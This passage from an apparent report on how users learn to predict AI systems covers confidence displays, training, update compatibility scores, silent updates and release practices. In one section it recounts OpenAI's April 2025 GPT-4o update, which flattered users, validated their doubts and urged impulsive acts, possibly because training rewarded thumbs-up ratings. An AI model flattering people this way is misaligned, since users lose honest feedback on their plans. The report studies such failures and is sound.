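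This is good evidence that people can use a verbal signal, but the matched wording was simulated, and no participant used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout. The researchers also chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. In ordinary use, a strong model's wording might be "sure" for nearly every answer, which would give users little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

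Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they chose a different one they were usually wrong, because they knew little about the subjects. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much unless a person can look it up or ask a colleague instead of guessing.

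### When the confidence display is itself unreliable

Many products that display confidence get it by asking the model how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident and worse calibrated when an answer was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. It recommends putting the answer in the user's message when asking for a confidence estimate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialized fields, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are accurate on average.

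An inflated confidence score can make a careful user worse off. Suppose the doctor accepts only predictions marked 95 percent or higher, well above her threshold of 90. She gains an average of 0.5 per accepted prediction if 95 percent of them are right, but loses an average of 0.5 if only 85 percent are.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three uncertainty displays of a kind that current models can supply. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an answer from a version of GPT-4o, and half of the answers were correct. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument. A third saw red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the rest saw no uncertainty information.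 Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Percentage for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

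None of the displays improved accuracy, and none clearly changed how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often overall. Those who saw a percentage for each step became less sure of their own answers and searched the web for only 25 percent of the questions, compared with 34 percent in the group without a display. Perhaps the diagram made them feel that the answers had already been checked.

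Another weakness of the highlighting is that a word's probability is not the probability that the statement is true. A model can assign similar probabilities to "illness" and "disease" with no uncertainty about the fact itself, or assign a high probability to a wrong dose.

Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test displays as users would encounter them, so they didn't select answers for the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from better estimates. It also agrees with Steyvers and colleagues more than it first appears to, since people's decisions became no more accurate in either study.

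### Describing how a system works or where it fails

A company could also teach its users about the system before they start, but even an accurate lesson may not help. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, participants who had learned how the writing assistant worked found it easier to use but left more errors in their letters. The difference in errors was fairly large, at 0.67 standard deviations.

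The lesson doesn't seem to have changed how people worked. Both groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and most people in both noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. Rismani and colleagues think that those who had the longer lesson may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar. The lesson may instead have reassured them. It explained that the assistant filters the model's suggestions before showing them, which might lead people to expect no mistakes, although two of every five suggestions contained a planted mistake.

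The groups also differed in their share of native English speakers, which could matter for spelling and grammar. The share was two thirds among those who watched the shorter video and 42 percent among those who watched the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this explained the flawed suggestions people accepted, but with 48 participants they could easily have missed such an effect.

Neither video covered the assistant's mistakes. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong instead told people how well an AI performed on particular groups of inputs. Their 225 participants judged whether reviews were fake and classified satellite images and birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. A general loss of trust could explain a fall in over-reliance but not this increase in reliance, so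 the increase is better evidence that people had become better at predicting the AI.

A description like this has to include an accuracy rate. If the doctor is told only that the system is less reliable for patients with kidney disease, she can't tell whether to accept its predictions for them. She should if it is right 94 percent of the time, but not if it is right 80 percent of the time. The hospital could estimate the rate by testing the system on past patients. If the system is right for 80 percent of patients with kidney disease and 98.75 percent of those without, a test on 40 patients from each group should produce about eight errors in the first group and none or one in the second.

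A description of when a system fails helps only if the user can recognize those cases. If the system fails on patients whose records came from an older database, an accurate description of that problem won't help a doctor who can't see where a record came from. The hospital could instead have the software mark those records.

### Practice with feedback

Users who have read about a weakness may still need practice to notice it. In the translation game by Han and colleagues, practice helped people with some knowledge of French, while those with only basic French mostly became more suspicious. Practice on randomly chosen cases is also slow. In 50 such cases, the doctor would see about ten patients from the group for which the system is 80 percent accurate, and there is an 11 percent chance that the system would be right about all ten. Even if she saw two errors, she might blame bad luck.

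A trainer can speed this up by choosing the cases. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues developed a method that looks for groups of inputs where people rely on an AI too much or too little, describes each group in words and has users practice on examples. The lessons improved accuracy by about 5 percent when people used an AI to find traffic lights in blurry pictures, but gave no clear benefit when people answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT's help. The method may work best when an AI's failures have a pattern that people can see.

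Training that uses selected failures can mislead users about how common errors are. If half the examples in a lesson are mistakes, a doctor may distrust a system that is right 95 percent of the time. Trainers should give the system's real error rate and follow the lesson with ordinary cases, so that users can practice accepting good predictions as well as rejecting bad ones.

The evidence that longer courses help is weaker. In the trial that NEJM Clinician describes, all the physicians had taken a course on AI, so the results can't show whether the planted errors would have done more damage without the course.

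Nobody knows how long the benefits of practice last, because the experiments by Han and Mozannar and their colleagues tested people in the same session as the training. It's also unclear whether what people learn transfers to other tasks, and it could do harm if it does. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their estimate of an AI's accuracy from one task to the next, so a lesson about its failures in arithmetic could make users avoid it for translation, which it may do very well. A trainer can check for this by testing users on a task that the lesson didn't cover.

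### Pauses and assistants that adapt to trust

Some interventions change how people use an answer without teaching them about the system. Forced reflection makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to wait or to give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is another reason not to choose a design on user satisfaction alone.

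Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to use such measures only when people needed them. In their experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

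Trust affected whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The AI's confidence percentages matched its accuracy, and the doctors got feedback after every case, so neither an accurate confidence display nor practice prevented these mistakes.

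The researchers then had the AI adapt its explanations to each person's trust rating. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons for its answer, which led people to reject 13 to 31 percent fewer correct answers. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and people accepted 10 to 23 percent fewer wrong answers. Giving everyone the same explanations all the time worked less well, and always giving reasons for the AI's answer made the doctors less accurate.

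Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance on the science questions. Showing people with low trust a false message that the AI was thinking had little effect.

These results are promising because people made better decisions, rather than just accepting fewer answers. But each condition had only 20 or 30 people, and the explanations may have changed who later reported high or low trust, which makes comparisons at those moments less reliable. The experiments also didn't test whether people could predict the AI better afterwards, without the explanations of each case or the extra time to think.

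Measuring trust would also be difficult in a real product. In the study, people reported their trust in the assistant after every problem, which few users would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from people's behavior, but none was accurate enough to identify when trust was high or low.

### What to choose for which gap

A deployer should first find out why users are making the mistake. Two doctors may accept the same wrong prediction, one because she doesn't know that the system performs poorly on patients like this one, and the other because she knows but is in a hurry. Describing the weakness would help only the first doctor, and requiring a pause before accepting the prediction might help only the second.

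| What is going wrong | What to try first | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Users don't know which cases the system gets wrong | A description of those cases with error rates, followed by practice on examples | They predict the system better on new cases |
| Users can't tell doubtful answers from sound ones | Wording based on confidence estimates that someone has checked on the same task, plus a way to verify doubtful answers | They check more of the wrong answers than the right ones |
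| Users know the weakness but accept too quickly | A short pause, or giving their own answer first | They accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting as many more right ones |
| Users reject good answers | Evidence for the answer, and results on similar cases | They accept more right answers without accepting as many more wrong ones |
| Users believe one specific false claim | A correction of that claim | They stop acting on it |
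| Users are wrong about what an agent can reach or change | Tighter permissions, then a plain statement of what remains | They can say correctly what the agent could do with an account or folder |

The evidence for these choices is uneven. The studies here cover advice and writing, not agents, so the choice in the last row is based only on reasoning about how to limit damage. No one has shown that a statement of permissions improves users' predictions. There is good evidence that confidence wording improves people's estimates, but not yet that it improves their decisions. A general notice costs almost nothing and may have legal uses, but deployers shouldn't count on it to help users catch errors.

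Interventions that slow people down should be judged by their cost per mistake prevented. Suppose a ten-second pause costs 17 cents of an employee's time, users accept a wrong answer once in 100 uses, and the pause prevents a tenth of those mistakes. It then prevents one mistake in every 1,000 uses, at a cost of about $170. That is worth paying to prevent a wrong drug dose, but not a typo in an internal memo. If the deployer can limit the pause to the tenth of cases where most errors occur, the cost per prevented mistake could fall to near $17, and users would have less reason to click through it without thinking.

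## What a model update does to users' predictions, and how to release one

Users learn about one version of a system, whether from training or from experience. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) recount in *What Lies Beneath?* how one driver's Tesla swerved toward a highway median at high speed after a September 2023 update to Full Self-Driving. The driver took over in time, and several others reported similar problems. These reports don't establish that the update was the cause. But the drivers had formed their expectations on earlier versions and had to discover the changes while driving.

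An update can cause trouble even when it makes a system better overall. If the new version fixes many errors but adds a few where users had learned to trust the old one, users will accept the new errors and may not notice the fixes.

### How a more accurate AI can lower a team's score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) with a 150-round version of the assembly-line game. Halfway through, they raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI adviser, from 80 to 85 percent for some workers.

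Some workers got a compatible update, meaning the new Marvin was still right wherever the old one had been. They did better than workers whose Marvin never changed. Others got an equally accurate update that made errors where the old Marvin had been right, and they did worse than workers who got no update.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a worker knows exactly where the old Marvin fails and accepts only its right recommendations. When the update adds an error the worker doesn't expect, the worker loses 16 cents on a round that used to earn 4, a difference of 20 cents. When the update fixes an error, the worker gains 4 cents, and only after learning to accept Marvin's recommendation there. One new error therefore cancels out five fixes. An update that fixes seven errors in every 100 rounds and adds two would raise accuracy to 85 percent but cost this worker 12 cents per 100 rounds, even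 after the worker had learned about all seven fixes.

In general, a new error leaves the user worse off by G + L and a fix leaves them better off by G, so one new error cancels out (G + L)/G fixes. For the doctor who gains 1 from a correct prediction and loses 9 from a wrong one, one new error cancels out ten fixes.

This applies only to users who have learned where a system fails. A worker who accepts every output earns more after any update that raises accuracy, wherever the errors are. Users with the best mental models of the old version can therefore lose the most from an incompatible update.

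The workers in the game learned the result of every decision immediately, so they could start correcting an outdated belief within a few rounds. The doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a patient returns to hospital, so her old rule could cause harm for much longer.

### How to measure compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

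C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the hospital tests two possible updates to the doctor's system on the records of 1,000 past patients. The old version is correct for 95 percent of them, but for only 80 percent of the 200 who have kidney disease. The doctor knows this and ignores the system's predictions for those patients. The figures are invented.

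| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about patients with kidney disease (of 200) | 160 | 198 | 180 |
| Right about everyone else (of 800) | 790 | 772 | 790 |
| Right in total | 950 | 970 | 970 |
| Old right answers that are still right | – | 932 | 950 |
| Compatibility score | – | 98.1% | 100% |
| Doctor's average gain if she keeps her rule | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Both updates are 97 percent accurate. But if the doctor keeps accepting predictions for everyone without kidney disease, update A lowers her average gain from 0.70 to 0.52, because she accepts 18 new errors. Even if she learned that A is now reliable for kidney patients and accepted those predictions too, her gain would only return to 0.70. Update B does her no harm but doesn't help her yet, because it has only just reached her threshold of 90 percent for kidney patients.

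Update A's score of 98.1 percent is only slightly higher than it would be if the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's. In that case, the new version would be right on about 97 percent of the cases the old version got right, because it is right on 97 percent of all cases. The score also counts all of the old version's right answers equally, including those for kidney patients, which the doctor ignores. A hospital that knows which predictions its doctors accept could calculate a separate score for those cases.

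Real updates can be far less compatible. Bansal and colleagues retrained models on more data for three kinds of prediction, including deaths in hospital. One retrained mortality model performed better overall than its predecessor but was right on only 40 percent of the cases the old model had got right. A doctor who had learned when to accept the old model's predictions would have had to learn this again for the new one.

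### Training a new version to keep old right answers

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing how they train it. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the model to reduce its total loss, a number that grows when the model is wrong or unsure. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. If ℓ(x) is the new version's loss on case x, and r(x) is 1 when the old version was right about x and 0 otherwise, training reduces the sum of

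ℓ(x) + λ r(x) ℓ(x).

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. With λ = 4, each case the old version got right counts five times as much as each case it got wrong. Since one new error cancels (G + L)/G fixes, a reasonable starting value for λ is L/G, which is 4 for the assembly-line game and 9 for the doctor. This is only a rough guide, because a model's loss isn't the same as its number of errors, and because the calculation assumes that users accept every right answer the old version gave.

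The penalty can reduce accuracy. If the model can either keep one old right answer or fix four old errors, a λ of 4 favors keeping the old answer, and the new version gets three fewer answers right than if it had fixed the errors. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility, and could make updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

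Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy for compatibility depends on who uses the system. A doctor who is new to it has no expectations from the old version, so she benefits from accuracy but gets little from compatibility. Hospitals also shouldn't hold back a version that fixes a dangerous failure just because it behaves differently in other cases. They can warn doctors about a few new errors, but the old version would keep harming patients while they waited for a perfectly compatible one.

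A company that rents a language model from OpenAI or Google usually can't retrain it this way. But it can calculate a compatibility score by running both versions on the same cases, if someone can judge which answers are right.

### Whether users notice a change

Incompatible updates would do less harm if users noticed that something had changed and became more careful. To test whether users notice, Mohanty and colleagues asked 252 online workers to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight searches, a face-recognition model suggested photos that might show the same person. The researchers chose at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

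The old model returned an average of 378 photos per search, while the new one returned 20 and ranked the right matches much higher. The screen showed the number of results for both searches, but participants were still right only 48.87 percent of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing.

Participants recognized 56.98 percent of the changes, but only 38.38 percent of the cases in which the model had stayed the same. They therefore reported a change in 61.62 percent of the cases without one, slightly more often than when there was one. They were inclined to think that the model had changed, whether it had or not. Mohanty and colleagues conclude instead that people were better at identifying changes than at noticing that nothing had changed.

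Changes were hard to spot in the test because most searches used a new portrait, so the results would have differed anyway. But the researchers made the task easier by asking participants to look for changes, a reminder that users at work don't get. A user with months of experience might do better than someone who has seen a model only a few times.

Participants responded to the new model's quality without identifying it. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated its accuracy at 34 on average, compared with 18 for the old one, and they spent about 17 seconds less per search. They also recognized 63 percent of the true matches among its results, up from 56 percent. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but that percentage excludes matches the model failed to find. In the researchers' test, the old model found 54 percent of the possible matches and the new one found 76 percent,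 so people using the new model probably found considerably more matches in total.

In this task, users benefited from an update without noticing it. They inspected the photos themselves, so they didn't have to know where the model failed. The assembly-line workers did have to know where Marvin failed, so an update that improved Marvin could make them worse off.

### What users make of a change they know about

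Users can be told that a model has changed and still not know how. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, after it added the newer model alongside the old one. The users knew there was a new model but not how it differed. For two weeks they could switch between the two models, and they kept diaries.

Their explanations contradicted one another. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features, such as beards and hairstyles. Two believed that the old model gave extra weight to hats. One found the old model slower, perhaps because it returned more photos to scroll through, although both models took the same time. Another suspected that the new model could read text in the pictures.

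Some of these theories may be harmless, but someone who believes that a model matches hats might dismiss a correct result because the man in it isn't wearing one. The diaries cover only ten users, so they can't show how often people make this kind of mistake.

The option to switch between versions was still useful. Participants preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. The old model occasionally found a match that the new one missed, and users could discover this only because the website kept both.

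The changes users notice most easily are not always the ones that matter. In an experiment reported in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), online workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would repay their loans, with advice from an AI that explained its reasons. Partway through, an update changed the explanations but not the advice. Participants noticed the change, but the researchers found no reliable effect on how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, however, where participants had some knowledge of their own, trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fitted that knowledge better and fell when they fitted it worse.

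The advice was identical in all groups, so differences in the AI's accuracy can't explain these changes in trust. If a company asks users after an update whether they trust the new version, the answers may mostly reflect whether the new version's explanations sound familiar.

### Two updates to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

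OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks several changes may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The new version did well on the usual tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. No test specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

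The trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it couldn't detect whether they could still tell what the answers meant. Suppose a user has shown GPT-4o her business plans for months and has learned that it praises about one in three. If a new version praises nine in ten, she can learn much less from its praise, but she may take it as seriously as ever and like the new version better. A compatibility score based on factual questions wouldn't detect this either, since the model could answer them all correctly while no longer objecting to bad plans.

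OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also said it would block a release over problems with the model's behavior, even when other measures look good.

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. It announced the change prominently, but users were still surprised. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, the company also replaced the menu for choosing a model with a program that sent each request to one of several versions of GPT-5. Some users said that this broke workflows they had built carefully, and others canceled their subscriptions.

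OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He also called it a mistake to have suddenly withdrawn models that people depended on in their work (ITPro, *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*). *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the backlash to GPT-5's colder manner.

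These complaints are weak evidence about prediction. Nobody measured whether people predicted GPT-5 less well than GPT-4o, and many of those who complained may just have missed GPT-4o's warmth. But automatic switching makes a model harder to learn. If two similar requests go to different versions, a user may see two levels of ability and think the wording caused the difference.

Notice would have helped in April, when users didn't know the model had changed. In August they knew, but they lacked time to adjust and a way to keep using the old version for work that depended on it.

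### Updates that nobody announces

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in a system's behavior that its provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. The behavior can change even when the model stays the same, because a provider can also change the hidden instructions a model receives, the filters that block some requests, or the rules that decide which model answers.

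Their Silent Updates Scorecard rates nine companies on what they disclose about such changes. Scores averaged 44.4 percent and ranged from about 22 percent for Meta to a little over 60 percent for OpenAI and Cohere. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, but many customers use an alias, a fixed name that the provider can point to a newer model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models, with ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine publish a list of which version each alias currently points to.

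Chatbot users get even less information. Seven of the companies run both a chatbot and a service for software developers, and none of them discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

Most of the nine publish detailed safety tests, but none lets an outsider verify that the version it tested is the one it serves. A hospital that reads a good test report can't check that it describes the model its doctors use. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each one by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm that it hasn't changed.

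One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score. The scorecard also measures only disclosure, not how often a company changes its models.

Other research shows that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to act as investors and decide how much money to give startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini sent the same prompts to a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, and the overall pattern of bias differed. For example, founders with French names received more than those with White American names in 2025 but not in 2026. A third test five weeks later found no clear change from the second, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference.

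The evidence supports only the pattern as a whole. None of the nine effects that Facchini measured changed clearly on its own in the strictest analysis. The 2025 records don't include the version name that OpenAI's system returned, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell what caused the change.

A year after the first audit, three of its four models were no longer available in the same way. Their providers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. Providers gave zero to six months' notice of such changes.

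Some changes are accidents. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. Chishti and colleagues also cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Extra formatting around the code is enough to stop it from running, so the model hadn't necessarily become that much worse at programming. A programmer who copies the code by hand would hardly notice the formatting, but a company whose software runs the code automatically would see most of its requests fail.

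### How to release an update

A hospital or company can't control when its provider develops a new model, but it can often decide when its own users switch and what they learn beforehand. Experiments with users support only some of the steps it could take.

| Step | Evidence from user studies |
|---|---|
| Pin the version in use | None, only good practice |
| Test both versions on cases weighted by what users rely on | Indirect, from the harm that new errors did in the assembly-line game |
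| Count the requests whose outcome changed | None, only good practice |
| Show users examples from before and after | One experiment with a simple game |
| Release in stages and keep the old version available | None on staging, and ten diaries on keeping both versions |
| Test users' predictions again | Indirect, from evidence that people miss changes |

Pinning a version means asking the provider for a specific dated model instead of an alias. The deployer should write down the model's retirement date, because a model that disappears at short notice forces a hurried switch. Facchini's results suggest that deployers should repeat a small set of tests every few weeks, even on a pinned version.

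The second step is to run the old and new versions on a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that shows whether an update has broken something that used to work. Chishti and colleagues recommend sorting the cases by type of risk, setting a minimum standard for each type and blocking the update if it fails any. In their small trial of 25 prompts on several versions of Claude, security code stayed fairly stable while data in strict formats often broke, a difference that a single average could have hidden. They wrote the prompts and chose the standards by judgment, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to tell when such a set covers enough.

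The weights should reflect what users accept without checking and how much a mistake would cost. At the company whose agent summarizes meetings and tidies folders, the average cost is $12 for a forgotten task, including those that someone catches, and $1,000 for a wrong deletion with backups in place. Suppose an update reduces the number of summaries with a forgotten task from 500 to 300 a year, out of 10,000, but raises the number of wrong deletions from two to six, out of 2,000 tidying requests. The new version would make 196 fewer errors a year but cost the company $1,600 more.

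Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose counting how often two versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or taking an action. If g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes the two versions choose for request x, the drift is

D = the share of requests for which g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x).

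Suppose an agent asks before deleting in 50 of 100 test cases, and its successor also asks in 50. If the successor stopped asking in five cases and started asking in five others, D is 10 percent even though the average is the same. Someone should read the five cases where it stopped asking.

Abbas and colleagues point out that D doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and that it misses changes in the content of an answer. With language models, some of D will also be due to chance. If an agent asks first in 90 percent of runs on every request, two runs of the same version will differ in whether it asks 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The deployer should therefore run the old version twice and compare D between those two runs with D between the old and new versions.

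The changed cases are also useful for showing users what is different. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people train a simple game character that collected colored balls and tried to avoid lava. Participants corrected its moves, and the researchers then replaced it with a version that better matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. The analysis covered 280 people.

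Replacements often made the character play worse across the game's 18 boards, even when it improved on the board the participant had corrected. In those cases, people who saw both versions on that board chose the one that was better overall only 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for people who saw them on the board where their scores differed most. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make things worse, but this general warning wasn't enough.

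Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so a company couldn't have identified the more useful kind just by asking which one users liked. However, the participants weren't experts, and demonstrations of a language model would have to be chosen from far more than 18 situations. The most striking difference may also be very rare. Showing doctors one spectacular new error could put them off a better system, so a hospital should also show them improvements and say how often each occurs.

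Such examples can go into the notice that announces the update. For the doctor, a useful notice of update A would give the date of the change and the system's accuracy for each group: it is now right about 99 percent of patients with kidney disease, up from 80, but right about 96.5 percent of everyone else, down from almost 99. A notice reading only "Improved accuracy" would be true, but it would encourage her to trust the system more for all patients. No study in this report compares notices of this kind, but the diaries from Civil War Photo Sleuth show how people respond to a notice without details.

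In a staged release, a few users get the new version first. This limits how many people a bad update can hurt, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If five of the company's employees try the new agent for four weeks, they will make about 15 tidying requests in total. If the agent makes three wrong deletions per 1,000 requests, they will have about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. A company can also miss a common problem in a staged release if it only measures whether people are pleased, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed.

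Keeping the old version available for a while gives users time to move work that depends on it. People who have never used the old version can start with the new one, since they have no expectations to unlearn.

The last step is to test users' predictions again, both on cases where the two versions differ and on cases where they don't, because users who have heard about new errors may start to doubt everything. Others may not revise their expectations at all, like some people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

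If the doctors still expect the old behavior after reading the notice and seeing the examples, the hospital can delay the switch or have the software mark the predictions that have become less reliable.
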